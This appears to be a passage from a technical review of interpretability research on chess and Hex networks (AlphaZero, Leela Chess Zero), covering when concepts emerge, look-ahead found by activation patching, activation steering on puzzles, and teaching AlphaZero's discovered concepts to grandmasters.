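The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. The main difference Kramnik saw was king safety in positions where the two sides had different kinds of pieces. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks against its own king, including those where the opponent sacrificed material for a long-term initiative, and overestimated its own attacks. He also found the 64,000-step version somewhat stronger in every respect.

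The versions trained for 64,000 and 128,000 steps again differed in king safety. The later version was much better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted material that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well, and won with the extra material. The published result of their match is 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which adds up to only 80 games, so at least one of the numbers is presumably a misprint.

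Kramnik's account agrees well with the regressions, and he reached it by a completely different method. It is still one expert's interpretation of one training run. He might also have noticed material first whatever the network had learned, because a player that keeps losing pieces in bad exchanges will rarely reach a position where its understanding of king safety decides the game.

McGrath and colleagues also compared the checkpoints in matches from selected openings, some tactical and some positional. Tactics are short, forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate, while positional play builds slower advantages such as better-placed pieces. The match results are weak evidence that AlphaZero learns tactics first, because a match score measures only the gap between two checkpoints. A small gap in positional openings could mean that both have learned positional play or that neither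 has. Kramnik's remark that the 64,000- and 128,000-step versions differed less in positional and endgame play is ambiguous in the same way.

A mistake may also do more damage in some of the openings than in others. In a sharp position, one error often loses at once, so a given difference in skill produces more wins and fewer draws than in a quiet position. A game that starts from a positional opening also may not stay positional. Weak players can leave a piece undefended in any opening, and a game decided that way is poor evidence of positional skill.

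### The sudden arrival of opening theory

White has 20 possible first moves. For about the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's policy head gives all of them roughly equal probability. Then two moves become popular within about 30,000 steps: 1.e4, which moves the pawn in front of the king two squares, and 1.d4, which does the same with the pawn in front of the queen. They are also the two most popular first moves in human chess. The network fully adopts 1.e4 as a sensible move in about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run.

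Black's replies follow the same pattern. Four of the 20 possible replies to 1.e4 (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) are the standard human answers. Together they have 20% of the probability at the start of training, as expected by chance, and their share grows to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. After 1.e4 e5, the network briefly favours both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3 for White, then drops 2.d4 almost as quickly as it picked it up. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* mentions that Go players similarly noticed standard human corner sequences appearing for a while in self-play training before the program abandoned them.

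McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network can recognise good openings only once it has the right concepts, particularly material and mobility. This is plausible because the policy head is trained to match the results of a search, and that search uses the value head to evaluate positions. If the value head responds only to material, 1.e4 and a passive move such as 1.a3 score about the same, because neither captures anything. The search then barely distinguishes between them, so it gives the policy head a nearly flat target. Once the value head also rewards mobility, a shallow search can find the advantage of 1.e4, which opens lines for the queen and a bishop.

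This explanation rests mostly on timing. The openings and the concepts change during the same period, and something else may drive both. For example, by 25,000 steps the network may be good enough at converting an advantage that the results of its games start to reflect the quality of the opening.

### Do humans and AlphaZero take the same path?

To compare AlphaZero with human history, McGrath and colleagues measured how widely each spreads its first moves. The measure is entropy:

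H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of a move and the sum runs over all the moves. If all 20 moves are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If a player always makes the same move, it is zero. If one move has a probability of 94% and another has 6%, it is about 0.33 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy turns it into an effective number of moves, meaning the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

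The entropy of AlphaZero's first-move choices starts at 4.32 bits, which corresponds to 20 equally likely moves. After a million training steps, it falls to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in the three training runs, or about 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 equally likely moves. In recorded human games, the entropy rose over time. It was 0.33 bits in games played between 1400 and 1800, because almost everyone opened with 1.e4. By the end of the twentieth century, 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 were also common, and the entropy of top-level play had risen to 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 equally likely moves.

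AlphaZero narrowed its range of openings, while humans widened theirs. This contrast is probably weaker evidence about how humans and networks learn than it first appears.

AlphaZero's starting point depends on how its designers set the initial weights. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* compares two untrained networks with different policy heads. One gave its three most probable moves a combined probability of only about 11%, while the other put nearly all its probability on a single move. The two would have generated different first games. A network like the second would start with an entropy near zero, lower than that of recorded human games.

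AlphaZero's entropy at the end of training isn't equivalent to the human figure either. It describes the preferences of a single network, trained on fast games with random noise added to encourage exploration, while the human figure describes a population. If half of all grandmasters always played 1.e4 and the other half always played 1.d4, the population would have an entropy of one bit even though no player ever varied their first move.

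McGrath and colleagues add that the human record mostly contains games by fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's includes its games as a beginner. If AlphaZero's record also started with its first competent games, the comparison would no longer include the initial 4.32 bits.

Late in training, AlphaZero develops a clear preference for 1.d4. McGrath and colleagues warn against reading much into this because it comes from fast, noisy self-play games.

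### The same position, two different answers

Chance matters more in some openings than in others. The Ruy Lopez (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5) is one of the oldest and most heavily studied. Black has two main replies, which many experts now consider equally good: 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence. Grandmasters long thought the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it at the top level.

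The table gives the policy head's probability for three replies after a million steps, in four training runs.

| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

AlphaZero ends up favoring the Berlin in two of four training runs and 3...a6 in the other two. In the run that McGrath and colleagues traced in detail, the Berlin becomes the preferred move at around 100,000 steps. No run ends near an even split between the two moves, which is odd if they are about equally good.

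The search rule may explain how AlphaZero comes to prefer one of two moves that it evaluates equally. When two moves have the same average evaluation, the rule divides the visits between them roughly in proportion to the probabilities from the policy head. Training then adjusts the policy head to match those visits, so it keeps the preference it already had. If one move gets 60% of the probability, training does not move it back towards 50%. A tiny difference in evaluation, or an error in the network's estimate, then gives one move extra visits, and the preference can grow from one round of training to the next.

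On this account, the strong preference is a product of the training loop and is almost no evidence of which move is better. Someone who looked at only one of these networks could easily have concluded that AlphaZero had refuted the Berlin, or that it had vindicated Kramnik's use of it. The disagreement between runs better supports the human view that neither move gives Black a clear advantage.

Other findings are much more stable. The order of the value weights and their approach to textbook piece values hold across three runs, within the error bars. The runs differ only in their random starting points, so their agreement can't show that the order would survive a change in architecture, inputs or training settings.

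At least some skills depend on the settings. In an earlier version of the system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the program searched less in the last part of very long games and left most of those positions out of the training data. The network often failed to win from winning positions. More games then reached the length limit, and the program labelled them with unreliable estimates, which further weakened the network's endgame play. At worst, 27% to 32% of games reached the limit. The network's endgame play recovered after the designer restored the missing positions and changed several other settings. A researcher who studied only the faulty run might have concluded that self-play learns endgames late.

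### Does material come first because of the game?

The nature of chess itself should lead a program to learn the value of material first. A program that plays almost at random wins mainly by checkmating its opponent by accident, which is more likely when it has more pieces and controls more squares. Material therefore predicts the result long before the program plays well. King safety matters less at this stage because an exposed king is a serious problem only if the opponent knows how to attack it.

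Hammersborg and Strümke give much the same explanation in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, where they trained self-play agents on small boards. Over 100 training rounds of 250 games each on a four-by-five board, probes first detected whether the agent was ahead in material. They could detect threats to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds and possible checkmates after about 50. Control of squares might also explain why space gets a weight so early in AlphaZero, though McGrath and colleagues don't test this.

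The small-board results also show how much the date assigned to a concept depends on the measurement. On a six-by-six board, Hammersborg and Strümke used a larger network with connections that carry information past each block, as AlphaZero's does. Their probes could detect both material and possible checkmates before any training. The untrained network had learned neither concept and had only preserved information from the input in a usable form. On the smaller board, some of what looks like learning about material may be a small network starting to keep information it had previously discarded.

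A concept can also become easiest to detect with probes only very late in AlphaZero's training, as the bishop pair does. The network may not learn a concept at the same time as it becomes easy to detect.

The value regression avoids this problem because it needs no probe, but it favours material in another way. Stockfish's material score is close to what a human means by material. Its king safety score is a rough formula, and a network could judge king safety well in ways the formula captures poorly. The regression would then give king safety too small a weight, which would take longer to become distinguishable from zero. Even if the network learned two concepts at the same time, the weight of the one that always matters less to the result would also become distinguishable from zero later.

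Material is also easier to compute than king safety, since it requires only a single weighted sum of the input. AlphaZero would probably learn an easier concept first even if both were equally useful for winning. The order of learning would then depend as much on the design of the input as on chess.

The evidence supports the claim that AlphaZero's play improves first in its handling of material. Kramnik saw this in the games without using Stockfish's formulas, and the accidental-checkmate explanation gives a plausible reason for it. The evidence that the network also represents material first during training is weaker, because material could appear first in the measurements if it is easier to compute or measured more accurately, not only if it is more useful.

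Changing the rules could help separate these explanations. In three-check chess, a player can also win by giving check three times, so an exposed king is dangerous even against an opponent who moves almost at random. A network trained on that game could use the same input grids for the pieces, and researchers could score its positions with the same Stockfish formulas. If the network learned king safety as early as material, or earlier, the order in ordinary chess would be due in good part to the rules. If it still learned king safety late, the more likely reason would be ease of computation or the crudeness of the formula.

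## Whether the networks use the concepts they encode: Leela Chess Zero and Hex

A probe can't show whether a network uses the concepts it encodes. Researchers have tested this in Hex, a simple connection game, by building positions where the right move depends on a concept, and in Leela Chess Zero by changing the network's activations.

### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to build an unbroken chain from the top edge to the bottom, and White tries to build one from left to right. Pieces stay where they are placed, and one player always wins.

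An opponent can easily block a chain that grows one cell at a time, so players learn patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge. In the diagram, X is a black piece, and each cell touches the cells on either side of it and the two nearest cells in each of the rows above and below.

```
    .   X   .
  .   a   b   .
    .   X   .
```

If White plays a or b, Black plays the other and connects the two pieces. White would need both moves at once to separate them, so Black can leave the gap open and play elsewhere, much as a Go player doesn't need to defend a group that has two eyes.

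Other concepts are about where not to move. A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect who wins, whichever colour fills it, so a piece placed there is wasted.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested an AlphaZero-style agent for nine concepts of this kind. The agent plays on a 9×9 board with 64 visits per move. As Black, it beats MoHex, a strong conventional program, in 92% of games. Black moves first and can always win with perfect play, so the agent makes at least one mistake in every game it loses as Black.

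The probes resemble those for AlphaZero's chess network but have a different control. Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards for each concept. In the boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's pieces at random. For the control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same arbitrary way and fitted the probe again. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. A concept's score is the probe's accuracy on the original boards minus its accuracy on the rearranged ones.

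### Positions that a bridge decides

To test whether the agent uses a bridge, Lovering and colleagues place one on the board and connect both its ends to Black's edges. They also connect White's pieces to White's edges, up to the gap in the bridge. White then plays one of the two cells in the gap. Black wins by playing the other cell, but if Black plays anywhere else, White breaks through and wins. The researchers make 100 positions for each concept.

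The positions have to be this forcing because the agent's training doesn't reward winning quickly. In one winning position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. If the agent ignores a bridge in a position like that, it may just have another way to win.

By the end of training, the agent can use all seven concepts that guarantee or prevent a connection. It does worse with dead cells and with captured cells, which one player already effectively owns. To pass those tests, the agent must avoid the cells for the rest of the game, but it still plays into them in about 25% of the tests. It may not recognise the cells, or it may be indifferent to wasting a move when it would win anyway. The probes also score lower on these two concepts, which fits either explanation, because training gives the agent little incentive to represent something that rarely changes the result.

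Passing a test doesn't require the concept either. Lovering and colleagues point out that the agent could pass all the forced tests with the single rule of blocking the opponent's chain when it is about to win. The tree search can also pass these tests by looking two moves ahead, so tests of the policy head alone are more informative about the network.

### The search finds a bridge before the network does

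Lovering and colleagues tested both the full agent and the policy head alone at checkpoints throughout training. The full agent starts to pass the tests about halfway through, before the policy head does. The probe scores also improve later than the agent's play. They infer that the search finds the concepts first and the network then learns them, because training pushes the policy head to match the search's choices.

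Another of their results supports this. The Hex network receives the board as a plain list of cells, so it has to learn which cells are neighbours. The search doesn't need to learn this because it applies the rules directly. The network's first layer begins to reflect the board's layout only about halfway through training, after the agent's first improvements on the tests. When those improvements appear, the search may be finding the right answers move by move, without the network representing a bridge.

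The exact order is less certain. Lovering and colleagues date the start of learning to the first checkpoint where a score is 5% above its starting value, but a 5% rise in the pass rate isn't obviously comparable to a 5% rise in a probe's accuracy. A linear probe could also miss an early version of the concept.

The same pattern can matter immediately or only later. A bridge that already connects to both of Black's edges wins the game, while an isolated bridge is only useful. Probes read short-term concepts, such as the winning bridge, best in the final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues found this arrangement even in networks with only two and four layers. They suggest that a short-term concept may take more layers to compute because computing it requires information from more of the board, or that it may sit near the output because it directly determines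 the next move. Only the second explanation would be evidence that the network uses the concept, and they ran no intervention that could distinguish it from the first.

### Leela's network and its puzzles

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened on activations to test whether Leela Chess Zero's network itself looks ahead to future moves. They used only the network's policy head, without the tree search. A slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search.

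The Leela network in the study was trained on games that an earlier Leela model played against itself using tree search. The new network learned to predict the search's choices and the games' results. This departs slightly from strict self-play, but the training objective is close to AlphaZero's.

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each of its 15 layers holds 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer also has 24 components, called attention heads, that move information between squares. Researchers can therefore change what the network has computed about a single square, or cut the connection between two squares.

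Jenner and colleagues took their positions from a collection of Lichess puzzles, in which only one move wins. They kept the puzzles that Leela's network solves and a much smaller network does not, since a simple rule of thumb is less likely to solve these. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly predictable. About 22,500 of the 900,000 puzzles remained.

### Activation patching on one puzzle

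In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should work out something about the rook's move before it chooses the knight's. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store this information on h4, and they tested the guess with activation patching:

1. Give the network the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
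2. Make a small change to the position (here it affects h6) after which the knight move is no longer good. Give the network this altered position and save its activations.
3. Give the network the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations for h4 with the ones saved from the altered position.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure how far the probability of the knight move falls.
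5. Repeat this for other squares and other layers.

If the probability falls a lot, the network needed information in the replaced activations to choose the knight move. The altered position must be chosen carefully. Adding an enemy pawn that attacks g6 would make the knight move bad for an obvious reason, and patching would then mostly show how the network handles attacked squares. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes for a typical position and looked for one that sharply lowered the probability Leela's network gave to the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network.

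In this puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer, where the altered square is still the main difference between the two positions. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, although the rook won't arrive there until White's next turn. In the late layers patching g6 has the largest effect, because the policy head computes a move's probability from the squares where it starts and ends.

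The same pattern appears across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measure the effect in log odds, which for a move with probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

At layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move will end lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. Among the 61 squares other than that one, the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest effect in each puzzle averages 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

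### Heads that connect present and future moves

The information on h4 can affect the choice of the knight move only if it reaches the squares involved in that move. One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the destination of the player's next move to the destination of the first move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by setting the strength of that one connection to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such connections, so a single one would be unlikely to matter this much by accident.

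Other heads mostly link squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the player's next move will bring a rook to some square, the network could use the rook heads to compute what the rook would do from there. To test this, the researchers cut the connections leading out of that square in the rook heads, except for the one to the rook's current position, and did the same with the knight and bishop heads in other puzzles. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Cutting connections in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

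This is probably the best evidence that the network does more than recognise familiar patterns. A network could have memorised that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when a rook can reach h4, and patching h4 would also hurt that network. But memorisation doesn't explain as easily why the network would need information about what the rook attacks from a square it hasn't reached yet.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the player's next move will end, given the destination of the first move. Its accuracy peaks at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. The accuracy is so high partly because Leela's network solves all of the puzzles, and each puzzle has a single best line of play.

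All these results apply to difficult tactical positions, most of which involve sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a piece there. The effects are noticeably weaker in the remaining puzzles. The network may rely much less on look-ahead in quiet positions, where strategic concepts such as pawn structure and space matter most.

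### How far ahead, and along how many lines?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles. The puzzle with the knight and the rook lasts three moves, counting both players' moves. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh appears to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, because his probe for it does only slightly better than one trained on a random network.

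The head in layer 12 seems to respond to a pattern of play more than to a particular depth. Its effect is strongest when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. With the exception of some groups of puzzles, this holds whether the sequence starts on the first, third or fifth move. This suggests that the network can reuse the mechanism. The head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't.

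Jenner and colleagues had studied only a single line of play, so Cruz looked for puzzles with two lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of at least 30%. About 600 of four million puzzles met this and his other conditions. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other.

Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. That seems right, but the result is weaker evidence that the network compares them. When two moves share most of the probability, anything that lowers the probability of one automatically raises that of the other, so the network could evaluate each line separately and still produce this result.

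Cruz's probes can predict the destinations of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, yet patching those squares has little effect on the network's choice. The network may encode this information without using it, but the experiment might also be unable to detect its use. In the puzzle above, Black's best reply to the knight move is the capture on g6. If patching removed that capture from the network's calculation, the knight move would look no worse, so there would be no reason for its probability to fall. Jenner and colleagues suggest this explanation for the weak effect of the opponent's replies in their own results.

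Cruz leaves open whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. He suggests testing the network on versions of chess with slightly different rules, where patterns learned from ordinary games would be less useful.

### Calculation is not a strategic concept

These experiments show that Leela's network uses information about specific squares and moves, but they provide little evidence that it reasons with concepts like king safety. A player can calculate that the rook gives checkmate on h4 without knowing what generally makes a king safe, and can judge that a king is unsafe without finding a forced win. The closest thing to a human concept here is checkmate, which comes from the rules. The same caution applies to the earlier finding that AlphaZero's network encodes whether the opponent threatens mate.

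Sandmann and colleagues studied positions where calculation and strategic preference appear to conflict. They compared the move preferences at each depth of a Leela network and found that an intermediate layer often ranks the winning move first while the full network chooses another move. They call these positions forgotten puzzles. Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

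In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, which the network usually replaces with a quiet move (neither a capture nor a check). About 46% of the solutions end in checkmate, and roughly half of those take only two moves by the player. In 97% of the puzzles, the value head still estimates a better chance of winning for the player after the solution than after the move the policy head selects.

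Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these positions and found that look-ahead still works much as usual. Patching the destination of the player's next move still has an unusually large effect, and probes can predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate-in-two, the network gives the solution a probability of only 5.8%, and cutting the single connection in layer 12 lowers it to 1.0%. The network therefore does use the result of its look-ahead in this position, but something else outweighs it.

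The training objective doesn't explain the forgetting either. When Sandmann and colleagues applied the search used in training to the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93% of the visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head would have been trained to choose the solution. They probably never did, and the network seems to apply a preference that works well in ordinary games to positions where that preference is wrong.

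### Steering the network away from safety

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that this was a preference for safe play. To measure it, they calculated how much the network's moves tend to change one of Stockfish's scores:

preference = Σ π(m) × Δc(m)

Here π(m) is the probability of a move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes a concept's score. Suppose a quiet move has a probability of 80% and improves the player's king safety by 20 points, while a sacrifice has a probability of 20% and worsens it by 40 points. The preference for king safety is then 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8. If the probabilities were swapped, it would be −28.

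They then worked out which change to a layer's activations would raise this preference fastest in the network's final output. Averaged over ordinary positions, this gives a direction **d** of length 1. The intervention adds a multiple of it to the activations:

**h**′ = **h** + α · r · **d**

where r is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the network towards moves that do less for the concept.

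The network improved most when the researchers reduced its preference for limiting the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the layer where most of the solutions disappear. Its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles that had not been used to choose the strength of the change (α). At the best strength (α = −0.5), the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Reducing the preference for the player's own king safety also helped. Changing the activations in random directions had much less effect, so the improvement depends on the direction of the change.

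This is an intervention related to king safety and threats, and it supports the claim that a preference for safe moves causes many of the mistakes. But puzzles are designed to favor aggressive play, since the winning move is often a sacrifice. The steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which suggests that the intervention works partly by making the network play more aggressively in general, as well as by restoring solutions it had already found.

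The intervention also can't show that the network represents king safety. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the direction from the effects of the network's moves, and such a direction exists for almost any property of moves. The same method could probably make the network favour moves to light squares, but that wouldn't show that the network has a concept of light squares. The researchers make only a limited claim here, describing Stockfish's scores as stand-ins for an unknown internal representation of safety.

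A more direct test would alter the representation itself. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes such a test on a language model trained on the moves of chess games. The test adds a direction from a probe, either for what stands on a square or for the players' skill, to the model's activations. If the model uses that information, its moves should change accordingly. Sparse autoencoders could supply other directions to test. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, one researcher has already used such autoencoders to study features of Leela's network associated with good and bad lines of play.

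For king safety, the direction could come from a probe like the one McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero. If the network uses the information the probe detects, pushing its activations along that direction towards "unsafe" should lower its evaluation of the position and make defensive moves more likely, while leaving its handling of material roughly unchanged. McGrath and colleagues did not run this experiment.

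## Teaching AlphaZero's own chess ideas to grandmasters

Most of the experiments so far look for human ideas in a network, so they can't find ideas in AlphaZero that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead searched AlphaZero's network for unfamiliar ideas and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

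"Move 37" in Go is a well-known example of an idea that came from a program. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played it in 2016 in its second game against Lee Sedol, surprising both him and the commentators. Go players still discuss it.

Schut and colleagues use the word "concept" more broadly than the probing studies do. They mean a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and can be represented as a direction in the network's activations, whether or not it has a name.

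### From two lines of play to a direction

The method starts with the tree search. In one published position, White's queen and rooks stand ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. If there is a reason for AlphaZero's choice of a plan like this, the activations along that line of play should differ consistently from those along a worse line.

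Let z⁺_t be the activations at some layer after t moves of the line the search prefers, and z⁻_t the activations after t moves of a worse line from the same position. Schut and colleagues look for a direction **u** that solves

minimise ‖**u**‖₁ subject to **u** · z⁺_t ≥ **u** · z⁻_t for every t ≤ T

The product **u** · z is the amount of the concept in a position, and T is the length of the line. Schut and colleagues want ideas that motivate a whole plan, so the constraint applies after every move, and a direction that separates only the final positions would fail. They also want a concept to contain nothing irrelevant, so they minimise ‖**u**‖₁, which pushes most of the entries to zero, as the same penalty does in McGrath's probes.

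For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. If the search gives two lines similar ratings and visit counts, the choice between them may be arbitrary, so the researchers discard the pair.

A single worse line leaves many possible directions. Schut and colleagues therefore add further worse lines that leave the preferred line one move later, two moves later and so on:

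**u** · z⁺_t ≥ **u** · z⁻_{t,j} for every t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

Here j is the point where the worse line branches off. They usually set T̃ to T − 5 so that even the last branch has some depth.

As written, these constraints also allow **u** = 0, which has the smallest possible norm, so a working version needs a positive gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap must be at least 1 and a layer has only three activations.

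| After move | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 4, 0, 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, −1, 0 |

The direction (0, −1, −1) produces a gap of 1 after both moves and has a norm of 2. The direction (½, 0, 0) gives weight to only one of the three activations and produces the same gaps with a norm of ½, so it is the solution.

The real problem is much less constrained than this. AlphaZero's layer 19 has 16,384 activations, while a line of ten moves with five worse branches gives at most 50 inequalities. With so few constraints, some direction will separate almost any two lines, including lines that differ for no interesting reason. Finding a direction is therefore very weak evidence of a concept, and the method depends on what the researchers do before and after finding one.

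### Choosing the positions and the layers

Schut and colleagues took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo rating points, so the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two policy heads ranked different moves highest. The differences between the versions must have arisen late in training, so these positions are less likely to depend on something elementary.

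To choose which layers to search for concepts, the researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games through the network, then counted how many independent directions each set of activations spans. At layer 19, the last one in the main stack, the activations from AlphaZero's games span 8,269 directions and those from the human games span 7,857. At layer 23, in the policy head, the counts are 6,771 and 6,544. The counts for the raw inputs are nearly equal (728 for AlphaZero, 730 for humans), so greater variety in the positions themselves probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers searched both layers.

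The difference of about 5% at layer 19 suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something missing from human games, though an extra direction could as easily be a quirk of the network as a strategic idea.

### Can another network learn it?

The teachability filter keeps a direction only if examples of it help a weaker network.

1. Find prototypes of the concept. These are other positions where the preferred line has more of **u** than a worse line after every move.
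2. Pick a student, which is the latest AlphaZero checkpoint whose policy head agrees with the finished network's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train the student on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the rest, by counting how often its top move now matches the teacher's.

In step 3 the student minimises

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher, π_student)

where each π is a policy head's distribution over moves, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero only when they are identical. The student therefore learns from the teacher's probabilities for all the moves, and never sees **u**.

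Any student might improve after lessons from a stronger player, so Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on unseen prototypes as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

This is good evidence that the prototypes are useful teaching material, but weaker evidence that they teach one specific idea, because students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes may be unusually instructive in general, perhaps because they come from positions on which two strong networks disagree.

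The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate directions, which mostly reflects how easily the optimisation produces directions that do not generalise.

### Is it new?

The novelty filter compares each surviving direction with AlphaZero's games and with human ones. Schut and colleagues summarise the activations from each collection with a set of basis directions, then try to rebuild **u** as a weighted sum of k of them:

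novelty = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions)

If the human directions leave an error of 0.6 and AlphaZero's leave 0.5, the novelty is 0.1. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

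They chose a numerical test because a verbal one would be hard to apply. Any description of a new idea has to use existing terms, so it will sound like something every grandmaster knows, such as a long-term sacrifice or a structural weakness. That seems a fair reason, but the number measures something narrower than human ignorance. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get to play it because opponents avoid the positions where it works. The comparison also favours AlphaZero, because each direction came from positions in AlphaZero's own games and should therefore be easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's basis. The advantage can't be overwhelming, since more than a quarter of the concepts still failed.

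### Four grandmasters, thirteen concepts

The four players rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all of them hold or have held a world championship title. Schut and colleagues gave each player a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In Phase 1 the players solved puzzles without help, in Phase 2 they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and in Phase 3 they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to Phase 1 or Phase 3 at random and never told the players what a concept was or which puzzles belonged together.

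An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published change for the fourth player is 6 points, which matches a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards.

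The grandmasters' comments were appreciative. They called ideas "clever" and "something new", and also "not natural". One said after seeing AlphaZero's solution that the idea was hard to spot.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one Phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster played 9.Be3, which develops a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, it retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black again to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

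Provoking a pawn move to weaken the king's shelter is an old idea. The unusual part is what AlphaZero's search does with the weakness.

Once the bishop is back on e3, Black castles. White's knight captures on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes that pawn. Black's knight then moves to g4, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White captures the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points on the textbook scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and has no immediate checkmate. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

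A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. White plays the quiet 21.Qd2 and, several moves later, sacrifices a pawn with b4, in front of White's king. In both puzzles, White improves a piece and then makes a sacrifice for long-term gain, despite the usual advice about material and king safety. The researchers admit that the common thread may not be obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterwards.

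For a further clue, they built a graph connecting the discovered directions to known concepts, which linked this direction to White's space and to recapturing pieces. Those links fit the two puzzles, but they would also fit many other chess plans.

### What did the players learn?

The evidence for the improvement comes from only a few puzzles. Players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, worse on two and the same on three. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

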